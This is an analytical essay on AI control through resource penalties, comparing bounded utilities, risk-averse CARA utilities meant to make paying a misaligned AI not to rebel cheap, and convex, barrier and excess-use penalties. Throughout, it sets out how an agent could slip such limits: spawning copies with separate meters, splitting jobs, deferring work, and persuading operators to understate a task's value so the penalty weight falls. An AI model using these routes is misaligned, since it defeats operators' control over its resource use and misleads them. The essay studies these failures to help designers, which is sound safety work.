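A finite bound on utility can be too high to limit resource use in practice. If the largest stake V is 10^12 and the penalty c is 1 per GPU-hour, the agent might use almost 10^12 GPU-hours, which is a million GPUs running for 114 years. The limit is V/c GPU-hours, so a designer who wants it to equal B hours has to know both the largest stake and the penalty.

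A bounded agent can also keep spending on a job that is almost certainly done. If its chance of success is already p, it has V · (1 − p) left to gain, so it may use up to

V · (1 − p)/c

further hours. With a stake of 10,000, a price of 1 and a 99% chance of success, that is another 100 hours. If compute is cheap and the price is only 0.001, it's 100,000 hours. An AI that gets full marks for one paperclip might go on inspecting the paperclip, installing cameras and making spares, because each precaution slightly raises the probability that at least one paperclip exists. The price is what eventually stops it. If the designer forgot to put a price on some resource, the bound puts no limit on how much of that resource the agent uses.

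Bounding the utility of each task doesn't bound the agent's total resource use. An agent that can gain at most 10,000 units of utility from each task and loses 1 for each hour it uses could justify up to 10,000 hours per task, or ten million hours over 1,000 tasks. If the agent can find or create new tasks for itself, the total has no limit. The designer could instead bound the sum of the utilities from all tasks. But an agent that had already gained 9,990 of a possible 10,000 would then use at most ten more hours, even on a task that mattered to its operator as much as the earlier ones.

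Running several copies of an agent raises the same issue. Thornley and MacAskill point out that the cost of paying AIs to cooperate depends on whether each copy cares about resources that go to the others. If copies care only about their own resources, developers have to pay each one. Likewise, a thousand copies that each care only about their own tasks have a thousand separate limits.

### When the penalty has a bound

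A bound on the penalty has the opposite effect to a bound on utility, because once the penalty reaches its maximum, using more resources adds nothing to it. Suppose a designer sets a penalty of 1 per GPU-hour, up to a maximum of 100, perhaps because the meter stops there. In the task with exponential returns, u(r) = 1 − exp(−0.1r), an agent with a stake of 10,000 uses 69 hours, as it would without the maximum. Its penalty of 69 and its expected loss of 10 from possible failure total 79, which is less than the penalty of 100 for unlimited hours.

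That total rises with the stake and reaches 100 at a stake of about 81,000, where the agent uses 90 hours. Above that stake, it does better to accept the maximum penalty, so its use jumps from 90 hours to every hour it can get. An agent with an ordinary linear penalty uses only 115 hours at a stake of a million. Tests at stakes below 81,000 would not reveal the jump.

Armstrong and Levinstein say that R has no bound, but their measure based on variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka can't exceed 1, because it is a difference between two probabilities. The whole penalty therefore can't exceed its weight. If u lies between 0 and 1 and the weight is above 1, a plan with the maximum impact still yields less than doing nothing. With a weight of 0.5, the AI could accept the maximum penalty in return for a score above 0.5, and it would have no reason to prefer a moderately disruptive plan to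 a far more disruptive one with the same measured impact.

The penalty also fails to limit resource use if every useful plan incurs the maximum. If all the agent's jobs take more than 100 hours and the penalty stops growing at 100, every job incurs the same penalty. This can deter the agent from starting a job of low value, but it can't affect how many hours the agent uses once it has started.

### Utilities that level off

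Many concave functions lie between a utility that rises in proportion to resources and one that stops at a fixed maximum. They rise more slowly as the agent gains more. An agent with a concave utility over money is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a guaranteed sum to a gamble with the same average payout. Only some concave functions have an upper bound.

The logarithm is the best-known example of an unbounded utility. Suppose the utility of w dollars is ln(1 + w). The agent's utility exceeds any number M once it has more than exp(M) − 1 dollars, so a large enough sum outweighs any fixed penalty. But the required sum grows exponentially with the penalty. If each GPU-hour carries a penalty of 1 unit of utility, an agent whose utility equals its dollars will use 100 hours for anything over $100, while the logarithmic agent needs about 10^43 dollars.

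Logarithmic utility protects well against stakes of a realistic size, but a mugger can still promise more than the world contains. A one-in-a-billion chance justifies spending a single hour only if the promised payoff is a number with about 434 million digits, which the mugger can describe in one line.

Thornley and MacAskill want AI companies to train AIs towards a concave utility that does have an upper bound. It is called constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, and their main example is

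u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future income. The first $500 brings the AI's utility to 0.993. All the rest of the universe's resources would add less than 0.007.

The purpose is to make it cheap to pay a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, not to rebel. Suppose the AI thinks that rebelling gives it a 50% chance of an enormous fortune and otherwise leaves it with nothing, and that if it cooperates, there is a 51% chance that people will pay it what they promised. An offer of about $394 is then enough to make cooperating the better choice for the AI. The table extends this calculation to other utilities and to a 60% chance of payment, with the fortune set at 10^30 dollars.

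| Utility of w dollars | Upper bound? | Offer needed at a 51% chance of payment | Offer needed at a 60% chance of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | No | $9.8 × 10^29 | $8.3 × 10^29 |
| ln(1 + w) | No | $2.6 × 10^29 | $10^25 |
| 1 − exp(−0.01w) | Yes | $394 | $179 |

The logarithmic AI is risk-averse, yet at a 51% chance of payment it still requires an offer of about a quarter of the fortune. An upper bound on utility keeps the offer small however large the fortune becomes, which concavity alone does not do here.

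The AI's utility also has to approach its bound at a low enough dollar amount. If the coefficient in the formula is 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the maximum utility is still 1, but the offer rises to $3.94 million. If the AI thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay, no offer works, because near the bound its choice depends almost entirely on the probabilities. A coefficient that is too high makes the AI overly risk-averse. Thornley and MacAskill warn that such an AI would give up a 51% chance of $394 to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success.

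They acknowledge that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe seems unwise. They recommend it anyway, because an AI's attitude to risk needn't seem sensible to people. They also argue that an AI wouldn't reason its way out of these preferences, since CARA satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility.

### Charging a risk-averse agent for resources

CARA doesn't combine well with a resource penalty. Thornley and MacAskill expect that their AIs needn't work less hard as they get richer, as long as developers avoid making the AIs' preferences sensitive to effort. A resource penalty introduces that sensitivity. With a penalty of 0.01 units of utility per GPU-hour, an agent with the CARA utility above and no money will use up to 63 GPU-hours to earn $100. Once it has $1,000, it will use only up to about ten seconds of GPU time to earn another $100.

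CARA also has no lower bound. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent version of the function, without the added 1, in which a loss of $500 has a utility of about −148 and a gain of $1,000 about −0.00005. With the same penalty of 0.01 per hour, an agent that starts with nothing won't use 100 hours to gain a fortune of any size, but it would use up to about 14,700 hours to avoid a $500 debt.

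The V/c limit exists only when the designer subtracts the penalty from the bounded utility as a separate term. If the agent instead pays for compute out of its own wealth, so that the cost is part of w, the limit disappears. CARA utility always rises with wealth, so the agent will spend a million dollars if it is certain to get back a million and one. It avoids risky spending, but its utility function puts no limit on spending that is certain to return more than it costs.

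### Whether training can produce a bound

A designer who writes an agent's objective can bound it, but a developer who trains a language model has to find out what the model learned. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offers models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 game tokens and a certain number of tokens. GPT-4.1 was risk-averse, with indifference at about 7.6 certain tokens. GPT-5.6 was indifferent at about 9.5, which the paper classifies as risk-neutral. The paper finds that newer models generally come closer to maximising expected value and often treat the amount of a good as its utility. Claude Opus 5 is more risk-averse, and Opus 5.5 is so cautious that it often refuses to choose.

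This gives some reason to doubt that models have low bounds by default, but small gambles can't show whether a bound exists. As Thornley and MacAskill note, an AI with a coefficient of 0.000001 is nearly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a half chance of $2,001. It would look risk-neutral in tests with 20 tokens, though its utility is bounded. Mikaelson and colleagues also used only even-odds gambles, and they say that very unlikely, extreme payoffs need separate study.

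Dhoot and colleagues tried to train the CARA function into four open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the formula, and trained each model to act as if it always had the description in its prompt. In one test question, the model has $70,000 and must choose between two gambles. The safer one has an 86% chance of winning $28,000, the other has a 78% chance of winning $890,000, and losing either costs the whole $70,000. The second is worth about $665,000 more on average. A CARA agent takes the first because $98,000 and $960,000 both give it almost exactly its maximum utility, so it picks the gamble with the lower chance of losing everything.

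On questions like this one, the trained Gemma models came close to matching copies that had the description in their prompts, while the Qwen models improved much less. The researchers also compared them with models trained directly on worked answers. When given a budget to allocate freely instead of a menu of options, those models often put all of it on the gamble. The larger Gemma model was instead too cautious on every question near the point of indifference. All four models also developed an unintended stronger preference for immediate rewards.

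The most important question for a resource penalty is whether risk aversion learned at small stakes persists at large ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) study this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* by training a model on low-stakes gambles. Thornley and MacAskill describe the results as substantial but imperfect generalisation to astronomically high stakes. The choices were hypothetical, and Thornley and MacAskill accept that gambles of $100,000 are very different from a real chance to take over the world, which developers can't safely offer as a test.

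## Convex and barrier penalties

A designer who can't bound an agent's utility can make the penalty steeper instead. With a convex penalty, each further hour of use adds more to the penalty than the hour before, and with a barrier penalty, the amount added per hour grows without limit as use approaches a set level B.

These penalties are easiest to compare when returns don't diminish, because then only the penalty can stop the agent. Suppose each GPU-hour gains the agent V units of utility, with no maximum score, so V is the stake per hour. A linear penalty then either stops the agent entirely or doesn't restrain it at all, as in the translation example.

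### Power penalties

Let the penalty be c · r^p, with p greater than 1. An extra hour gains V and adds about c · p · r^(p − 1) to the penalty. The agent stops where the two are equal, which gives

r* = (V/(cp))^(1/(p − 1))

With c = 1 and p = 2, the agent uses 50 hours when V is 100 and 5,000 hours when V is 10,000. With p = 3, it uses about 5.8 hours and 58 hours for the same two stakes. Multiplying the stake by k multiplies use by k^(1/(p − 1)), so a power only slightly above 1 is a weak restraint. With p = 1.5, the same increase in V raises use from about 4,400 hours to 44 million.

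The total penalty is always 1/p of the gain. With p = 2, the agent with V = 100 gains 5,000 units and incurs a penalty of 2,500, while the agent with V = 10,000 gains 50 million and incurs a penalty of 25 million. An operator who monitored only the ratio of penalty to gain would see no difference between the two agents.

With a much steeper penalty curve, the agent's use grows very slowly as V rises, but it still has no limit. If the penalty is exp(r) − 1, the agent uses ln(V) hours, which is 4.6 when V is 100 and 13.8 when V is a million.

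The same is true of any penalty P that is finite everywhere. For any number of hours r, the agent gains at least V more by using r + 1 hours than by using r or fewer, and its penalty rises by at most P(r + 1). So if the stake V is above P(r + 1), the agent uses more than r hours.

A power penalty limits resource use more effectively when the task score can't exceed 1. A plan that uses r hours is then worth carrying out only if c · r^p is less than the stake V, so the maximum number of hours an agent will use falls from V/c under a linear penalty to (V/c)^(1/p). For a stake of 10,000 and c = 1, the maximum is 10,000 hours under a linear penalty, 100 under a squared one and about 22 under a cubed one.

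But the agent does worse on small tasks. In the earlier example with exponential returns, changing the penalty from r to r² cuts use from 115 hours to 66 at a stake of a million. At a stake of 100, it cuts use from 23 hours to 3.5, which raises the chance of failure from 10% to 70%.

The unit of measurement also matters more for a squared penalty than for a linear one. Ten hours squared is 100, but 600 minutes squared is 360,000. A team that switches from hours to minutes has to divide the weight of a squared penalty by 3,600 to leave the agent's choices unchanged.

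### Barrier penalties

The usual barrier penalty is

−m · ln(1 − r/B)

where m is the barrier's weight. The penalty is 0 when the agent uses nothing and grows without limit as r approaches B. An extra hour adds about m/(B − r), and setting that equal to V gives

r* = B − m/V

With B and m both equal to 100, the agent uses 90 hours when V is 10, 99.9 hours when V is 1,000, and about a third of a second less than 100 hours when V is a million. As the stake grows, the agent's use gets closer to B but never reaches it.

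The unused m/V hours are worth V each, so the barrier reduces the agent's gain by m units, whatever the stake. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove a general version in *Convex Optimization* for problems with diminishing returns and several limits. The best result under a logarithmic barrier falls short of the best result under the limits alone by at most the barrier's weight times the number of limits.

Boyd and Vandenberghe also point out that the basic method has to start strictly inside the limits. Suppose an agent is already running 120 GPUs when its designer sets a limit of 100. Then 1 − r/B is negative and has no logarithm, so the penalty can't rank 110 GPUs above 120. They suggest first running a separate search, which finds a starting point inside the limits if one exists.

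*IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) introduced this barrier to reinforcement learning as a smooth replacement for a penalty that is zero within the limit and infinite beyond it. The limit applied to the average cost of a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. In one simulation, the agent collected apples and could hit at most one bomb per game on average. The agent trained with the barrier hit about 0.25 bombs per game, while under a rival method the average rose to the limit of one. Liu and colleagues also found that weakening the barrier raised both the reward and the cost.

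Later tests were less favourable to the barrier method. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, compared a dozen methods on nine simulated robot tasks, with an average cost limit of 25 for offences such as speeding or entering unsafe areas. The barrier method exceeded the limit on eight tasks, with averages between 25.6 and 34.7. Belouadah and colleagues note that the method needs to start within the limit, which an untrained robot may not do. Noise is probably another cause, because training uses sampled estimates of the average cost, which can be within the limit when the true average is above it. The formula r* = B − m/V doesn't account for this noise, since it describes an agent that knows exactly how much it will use.

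### Charging only for the excess

Power and barrier penalties both charge for hours that the designer is happy to allow. An excess penalty charges only for hours beyond B. The linear version is

c · max(0, r − B)

Each hour the agent uses gains it V, and each hour beyond B also incurs a penalty of c. The agent stops at exactly B if c is greater than V, and uses every hour it can get if c is less than V. When returns diminish, any c above the shadow price of B (the value of one more hour at that point) is enough to stop the agent at B, so c doesn't have to be set precisely.

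The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* gives the general theorem and a one-line example. The example minimizes x subject to x ≥ 1, with a fixed penalty for each unit x falls below 1. If the penalty per unit is greater than 1, the best x is exactly 1, but if it is less than 1, lowering x always improves the objective, so x decreases without limit.

Penalizing only excess use solves one of the problems with a uniform penalty. In the example with exponential returns, a uniform penalty of 674 per hour held the agent with a stake of a million to 50 hours, but it made agents with small stakes do nothing. A penalty of 700 for each hour beyond 50 also holds the first agent to 50 hours, and it lets the others work. They will use all 50 hours, since those carry no penalty, so the designer may want to add a small penalty on every hour. A large enough stake still outweighs the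 penalty on excess hours. At a stake of 100 million, the agent uses 96 hours.

The theorem guarantees only that B is better than nearby alternatives, so an agent may still exceed B by a larger amount when a task pays off all at once. Suppose B is 50 hours and the task needs 60. An agent at 50 hours gains nothing from one more, so the shadow price is zero. But it gains V from ten more, and it will use them if V is above 10c. If V is 10,000, the charge c must be at least 1,000 per hour to remove that incentive.

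A squared charge on the excess, c · (r − B)², never holds the limit exactly. The agent stops where 2c · (r − B) equals V, so

r* = B + V/(2c)

With a budget B of 100 hours and a penalty weight c of 1, the agent uses 105 hours when V is 10 and 600 hours when V is 1,000. When V is 1,000, raising c to 500 cuts the overrun from 500 hours to one hour, and raising it to 50,000 cuts the overrun to 36 seconds. The overrun shrinks to zero only as c goes to infinity, because the first moments beyond B add almost no penalty at any finite weight.

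A quadratic penalty can fail completely when violating the constraint brings increasing returns. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* includes a problem in which the gain grows with the square of the violation. If the penalty weight is too low, the gain outgrows the penalty and the violation is unbounded.

Designers of learning systems still use squared charges because they are smooth. A linear charge has a kink at B, where its slope jumps from 0 to c, and kinks complicate training methods that follow slopes. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) use a squared charge in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* to train agents that explore within limits. Their guarantee allows a small overrun, and its size depends on the accuracy the designer asks for. For problems that already have kinks, they prefer the linear charge.

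According to an appendix to the paper by Belouadah and colleagues, smooth penalties in reinforcement learning typically need an infinite weight to enforce a limit exactly, while certain penalties with kinks can do so at a finite weight under extra conditions. Large weights magnify noise in training and can make the agent too cautious. One method the paper tests combines a linear and a squared penalty and raises the weight during training. On four of the nine tasks, the constrained quantity averaged only about 11 to 14 under this method, against a limit of 25.

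A designer can also combine a linear charge with a squared one. With V = 1,000 and a squared charge of weight 1, the overrun is 500 hours. Adding a linear charge of 900 per excess hour cuts it to 50 hours. *CSPO* describes a method of this kind, in which the linear part adapts during training and the squared part applies only beyond the limit. The squared part is stronger where small changes to the agent barely affect the quantity being limited, and weaker where they affect it a lot, so that the agent returns to the limit without overshooting.

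With gains of V per hour, the penalties compare as follows.

| Penalty | Hours at V = 100 | Hours at V = 10,000 | Hours at V = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r² | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| r³ | 5.8 | 58 | 577 |
| −100 · ln(1 − r/100) | 99 | 99.99 | 99.9999 |
| 1,000 per hour beyond 100 | 100 | All available | All available |
| (r − 100)² beyond 100 | 150 | 5,100 | 500,100 |

### Splitting a job among copies

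All of these figures assume that one meter counts every hour. Suppose instead that an agent divides a job of r hours equally among n copies of itself, and each copy incurs its own power penalty. The total penalty is

n · c · (r/n)^p = c · r^p / n^(p − 1)

Under a squared penalty with c = 1, one agent that works for 100 hours incurs a penalty of 10,000 units. A hundred copies that work for one hour each use the same amount of compute but incur 100 units in total. Under a cubed penalty, the same split reduces the total from a million units to 100. A linear penalty doesn't have this weakness, because the total penalty for 100 hours is the same however the agent divides them.

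Adding a start-up penalty for each copy doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each copy adds 25 units to the penalty when it starts. The agent gets the lowest penalty per hour by running each copy for five hours, which adds 25 units for the start and 25 for the hours, or 10 units per hour. A larger job needs more copies. The designer wrote a squared penalty, but it in effect becomes a linear penalty of 10 units per hour, and the agent will use every hour it can get if V is above 10. For a start-up penalty of k, the penalty per hour is 2√(ck).

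An agent can get around barriers and excess charges, too, by dividing its work among copies. If each copy has its own limit of 100 hours, a hundred copies can use nearly 10,000 hours without any of them reaching it. The agent can also divide its work over time. A squared charge on each tool call favours many short calls, and a squared charge on each task favours splitting one project into twenty tasks.

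The designer therefore has to add up use across copies, steps and tasks before applying the penalty. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, do this across steps. They include the running total in the information the agent acts on, and the penalty starts when that total passes the limit. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, deals with copies by requiring every sub-agent to inherit the original agent's utilities. For a resource penalty, the copies also have to share one total, because a new copy with its own meter would start again from zero.

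When a convex penalty applies to an agent's total use across tasks, the penalty a task adds depends on how much the agent has already used. Under a squared penalty with c = 1, the first hour of a task adds 1 unit if the agent has used no hours so far and 101 units if it has already used 50. If the total resets each month, the agent has a reason to postpone work until the next month, even when its operator needs the result today.

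### Infinite penalties when use is uncertain

A barrier gives any overrun an infinite penalty, which finite stakes can't outweigh, but it also prevents expected utility from distinguishing small risks of an overrun from large ones. Agents rarely know exactly how many hours a job will take, so even a careful plan may have some chance of overrunning. A plan with a one-in-a-million chance and a plan with a 99% chance both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so they rank equally, although anyone who cared about the limit would prefer the first.

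If some plan is certain to stay within B, the agent picks the best such plan, which may be to do nothing. If even doing nothing carries some risk of exceeding B, perhaps because a background process could hang and keep running, every plan has an expected utility of minus infinity, and the agent has no basis for choosing between shutting down carefully and using every GPU it can reach.

Jiang and colleagues prove that an infinite penalty weight makes the agent maximise its reward without exceeding the limit in any possible run. Their example is an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery is empty. The agent has to track its use because the remaining charge determines whether another detour is safe. But the result is useful only if some way of acting is certain to stay within the limit.

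They also show how large a finite weight has to be to keep the chance of an overrun small. Suppose the best plan that ignores the limit is worth 10,000 units, and the best plan that is certain to respect it is worth 4,000. The agent can always choose the second plan, so it never accepts an expected penalty of more than 6,000. In their scheme, an overrun makes the agent pay for all its hours, including those within the limit. If B is 100 hours, an overrun therefore costs at least 100c, and

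(chance of overrun) × 100c ≤ 6,000

A weight of 6,000 per hour is enough to keep the chance of an overrun at or below 1%. A limit of 0.1% requires a weight of 60,000, or 600,000 if everything at stake is also ten times as valuable. So the designer can make an overrun as unlikely as they want with a finite weight, but the weight has to rise in proportion to the stakes.

Software can make an infinite penalty finite without the designer noticing. The logarithm of zero causes errors, so a programmer might replace any value of 1 − r/B below 10^−8 with 10^−8. With B = m = 100, the penalty can then never exceed 1,842 units. If 1,000 hours are available, using all of them gives higher utility than staying below the barrier once V exceeds about 1.87. At that point, use jumps from about 47 hours to 1,000, just as it jumped under the penalty with a maximum of 100.

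### Strict priority

Another way to avoid the ties is to rank plans by two criteria in strict order. The agent first compares the plans' chances of overrunning B, and considers the task only if those chances are equal. This ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. The agent now prefers a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of overrun to one with a 99% chance, and no stake, bounded or unbounded, can outweigh the limit.

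The drawback is that no task gain justifies even a tiny added risk of overrun. Suppose finishing a job carries a two-in-a-billion chance of overrun, and doing nothing carries a one-in-a-billion chance. The agent does nothing, whether the job is worth 10 units or 10 billion. Since two plans rarely have exactly the same chance of overrun, the task may hardly ever affect what the agent does. The agent might instead spend its permitted hours repeatedly checking its meter.

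Nayebi gets much of the effect of strict priority from a weighted sum. The work concerns corrigible agents, which let people correct them or shut them down. The agent has five goals, in descending order of weight: waiting for human approval, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure on a higher goal. For impact, the condition is roughly that

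(impact weight) × (smallest non-zero impact) > (task weight) × (task's whole range of utility)

The condition can hold only if the task's utility is bounded and there is a smallest non-zero impact. For resources, that impact is the smallest overrun the meter can record. If the stake is 10,000 and the meter counts whole hours, the penalty must exceed 10,000 per excess hour. If the meter counts seconds, the penalty must exceed 36 million per excess hour. If an overrun can be arbitrarily small, no finite hourly penalty is enough.

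Unlike a lexicographic ranking, a finite penalty also lets the agent accept small risks of an overrun. At just over 10,000 units per excess hour, a one-in-a-million chance of a one-hour overrun reduces expected utility by only about 0.01 units. The agent would never choose a guaranteed overrun, but it would take that risk for any gain above 0.01. For most purposes this is an improvement, because the agent can still get its work done.

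A trained agent will have learned its goals imperfectly, and Nayebi bounds the chance that this causes a failure in a single decision. The bound is the total error multiplied by the sum of 1/margin over three safety margins, where a margin measures how far the weights exceed the minimum. With an error of 0.1 and three margins of 10, the bound is 3%. Doubling every weight doesn't lower the bound, because it doubles the error in the agent's utility along with the margins.

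The guarantee for a series of decisions needs much stronger assumptions. It covers an agent that multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor γ, and it requires every margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its maximum utility. One of the margins can't be larger than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times the fourth weight, so γ must be below 1/9. The theorem therefore applies only to agents that value a reward one step ahead at less than a ninth of the same reward now. An agent working through a 50-hour job would have to look much further ahead.

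A designer can relax strict priority by setting a tolerance. The agent then treats all plans with less than, say, a one-in-a-million chance of overrun as equally safe, and picks the one that does the task best. The limit still takes priority over the task, but the agent doesn't refuse useful work over negligible risks. But as with hours, the designer has to add up the risk across tasks and copies, since a thousand tasks at one in a million each have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of at least one overrun.

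## Setting the penalty weight for tasks of different value

Suppose an agent does three tasks, worth 1, 100 and 10,000 units of utility. Spending r GPU-hours on a task yields a fraction u(r) = 1 − 1/(1 + r) of its value, and the designer subtracts 1 unit per GPU-hour on every task. By the square-root rule, the agent uses no GPU-hours on the first task, 9 on the second and 99 on the third.

No other weight suits all three tasks. At a weight of 0.01, the smallest task gets 9 hours but the largest gets 999. At a weight of 100, the largest gets 9 hours and the other two get none.

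If an hour is really worth 1 unit to the operator, then 0, 9 and 99 hours are the right amounts. But a designer may want a limit for some other reason, or may be penalizing something without a market price, such as impact. They then need a way to set the weight, and each known method requires them to know something different.

### Turning a dial

Setting the weight by trial and error requires the least knowledge. Armstrong and Levinstein describe starting with a weight so large that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI takes some action that helps with its task. The designer only has to recognise useful work, and doesn't have to estimate the stake or the returns.

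Armstrong and Levinstein don't think lowering the weight step by step is especially safe, because designers who don't know the right weight also don't know how quickly to approach it. The designers might lower the weight a million times while the AI does nothing, and the next step might skip all the safe values and reach one at which the AI is dangerous.

Suppose the best reasonable plan scores 0.7 with an impact of 1, and catastrophic plans become attractive at weights below 0.1. A designer starts at a weight of 1,000,000 and subtracts 1 each time. After 999,999 steps the weight is 1 and the AI still does nothing, because the plan would yield 0.7 − 1. The next step removes the penalty, which makes catastrophic plans attractive. A designer who instead halves the weight each time reaches 0.24 after 22 steps, and the AI carries out the reasonable plan.

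Halving works here because the safe range is wide. Some tasks have no safe range, so smaller steps would not help. Suppose a task is worth 10,000. A careful plan uses 40 hours and scores 0.6, and a wasteful plan uses 60 hours and scores 1. The careful plan is better than doing nothing only at weights below 150. The wasteful plan is better than doing nothing at weights below about 167, and better than the careful plan at weights below 200. So as the weight falls through 167, the agent goes from using no hours to using 60, and it never chooses the careful plan.

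Armstrong and Levinstein suspect that the safe range is often empty when the penalty is on impact. The mere news that the AI had done something might spread and affect economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI, so the AI might have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact. A penalty on GPU-hours doesn't have this problem, because the spread of news doesn't change how many hours the AI used. But a jump like the one from 0 to 60 hours can happen with any resource if returns don't diminish.

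The people who set the penalty weight may also loosen it too far. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner proposes giving the AI a small impact budget and raising it slowly. Nobody knows what plans the next increase will permit until they try it, so Turner advises stopping as soon as the system is useful. Turner accepts the objection that this invites abuse by greedy human reasoning. A team that has just had better results from a larger budget will be tempted to raise it again. Turner found no reliable way to compute the lowest workable budget automatically without building in human values, and so still prefers raising it by hand.

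For a neural network, the search also takes a lot of computation, because each new weight can require a full training run. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper they have since revised, give an example in which a network had to do its job with at least half of its parameters set to zero. The first two runs left 25% and 85% of the parameters in use, on either side of the 50% target. Five more runs, each splitting the remaining interval, brought the network to within a percentage point of the target, so finding one weight took seven training runs.

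Their search was fast because it could approach the target from both sides. If the penalty weight is too low and a network keeps 85% of its parameters, the team can throw the network away. Someone who fears what an agent might do at too low a weight has to start with a high weight and lower it.

The designer now has a weight for one task, but Ramirez and colleagues say that weights rarely transfer to another network or task, because their effect depends on the scale and shape of both the task score and the constrained quantity. In the opening example, a weight of 1 looks right on the task worth 100 but lets the next task take 99 hours.

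### A margin between useful and harmful plans

A designer can turn the dial more confidently if they can show that useful plans appear well before harmful ones. TurnTrout's Theorem 11 gives a condition for this. Let the acceptable plans have scores from u_low to u_high and an impact of at most I_ok, and let every catastrophic plan have an impact of at least I_bad. All scores lie between 0 and 1. The simple version of the condition is

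(I_bad/I_ok) · (u_high − u_low) ≥ 1 + α

If it holds, an acceptable plan is sure to have become optimal at a weight at least 1 + α times the highest weight at which a catastrophic plan could be optimal. TurnTrout calls this α-buffering.

In the example from the discussion of bounded utility, the impact ratio is 10 and the scores of acceptable plans span 0.3. The left-hand side is 3, so α is 2, which matches the safe weights of 0.1 to 0.3.

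The simple version is pessimistic, because it compares a catastrophic plan with getting nothing. By the time a catastrophic plan becomes tempting, the AI already has an acceptable plan that scores at least u_low. The catastrophic plan can add at most 1 − u_low to that score, and it adds at least I_bad − I_ok to the impact. The refined condition is therefore

[(I_bad − I_ok)/I_ok] · (u_high − u_low)/(1 − u_low) ≥ 1 + α

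If the worst acceptable plan scores 0.4, the left-hand side is 9 × 0.3/0.6 = 4.5, so α is 3.5. The post calls this "4.5-buffering", but 4.5 is the ratio 1 + α. One of the post's exercises follows the formula correctly, with a ratio of 3.6 for 2.6-buffering. The lower end of the safe range falls from 0.1 to 0.6/9, or about 0.067, while the upper end stays at 0.3.

The ratio also limits how quickly the designer can safely lower the weight. If each step divides the weight by less than 4.5, no step can jump from above the safe range to below it. The designer can't locate the range from the ratio alone, because that requires the impacts themselves, in the same units as the penalty. With all four numbers, they can set a suitable weight on the first try.

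With resources measured in GPU-hours, the theorem gives a range of safe weights for tasks of different value. Suppose an acceptable result takes at most 50 hours, 500 hours or more is intolerable, and the scores are as before. A stake of V multiplies every utility by V, so the safe weights run from 0.6V/450 to 0.3V/50. That range is about 0.13 to 0.6 for a stake of 100 and about 13 to 60 for a stake of 10,000, so no weight lies in both ranges. One weight can have the theorem's guarantee on two tasks only if the larger stake is at most 4.5 times the smaller.

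To cover a hundredfold difference in stakes, the ratio 1 + α must be 100, so the intolerable plans must use at least 201 times as many hours as the acceptable ones. For a 50-hour job, that is 10,050 hours, and a designer who can tolerate that much use has little need for a penalty. If the agent must stop at the 50 hours the job takes, the margin is zero and the theorem provides no guarantee.

The formula's inputs are also hard to establish. The value of I_bad has to hold for every catastrophic plan, including plans nobody has thought of. If the agent finds a way to do the same damage with a tenth of the impact, the margin disappears even though the weight hasn't changed. TurnTrout accepts that reasoning about these numbers will remain informal. The theorem still seems useful because it directs that reasoning to the right quantities. It leads to claims that someone can dispute, such as "catastrophes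 have at least ten times the impact", instead of "the penalty is probably large enough".

### Scaling the penalty with the stake

A more direct remedy is to make the weight proportional to the stake. With c = kV, the objective becomes

V · [u(r) − k · r]

and V no longer affects the choice of r. Scoring every task from 0 to 1 and keeping one weight for all of them does the same thing. In the opening example, k = 0.01 gives every task 9 hours, so the stake can't outweigh the penalty however large it is.

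But the agent also spends 9 hours on the trivial task. If an hour costs the operator 1 unit, the operator pays 9 units for a 90% chance of gaining 1. The agent also stops at 90% on the task worth 10,000, where another 90 hours would have raised the chance of success to 99%, for an expected gain of 900 units at a cost of 90.

A designer can compromise by raising the weight more slowly than the stake, for instance in proportion to its square root.

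| Weight | Hours at V = 1 | Hours at V = 100 | Hours at V = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 99 |
| √V/10 | 2.2 | 9 | 31 |
| V/100 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With the middle rule, resource use still grows without limit as the stake grows, but here a ten-thousandfold increase in the stake multiplies use by about 14. There is no mathematical reason to choose the square root over another power, so the designer has to decide how much more the agent should be able to use on an important task.

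Some countries, such as Finland, set certain traffic fines in proportion to the driver's income, because a fixed fine that hurts a nurse may not matter to a millionaire. But these fines don't scale with what the driver gains by speeding, so a poor driver racing to a hospital might still find the fine worth paying. A penalty weight has to scale with the gain from the task, which, unlike income, is not officially recorded.

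So the designer needs an estimate of V. Call it W, and let the weight be W/100. If the agent's own estimate of the stake is V, it uses

r* = 10 · √(V/W) − 1

hours. An error that both estimates share cancels out. If the agent thinks the task is worth 100 times as much as the designer thinks, it uses 99 hours instead of 9. This is the likely situation when an agent that is supposed to process invoices discovers something its designer didn't foresee, since W still describes an invoice.

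The agent also has a reason to keep W low. If it can persuade its operator that a task worth 10,000 is worth only 100, the weight falls from 100 to 1, and the agent's utility rises from 9,000 − 900 = 8,100 to 9,900 − 99 = 9,801. A fixed weight removes this incentive because it doesn't depend on what the agent reports about the stake. The estimate of the task's value therefore has to come from a source the agent can't influence, such as a contract price that the operator records before the work begins.

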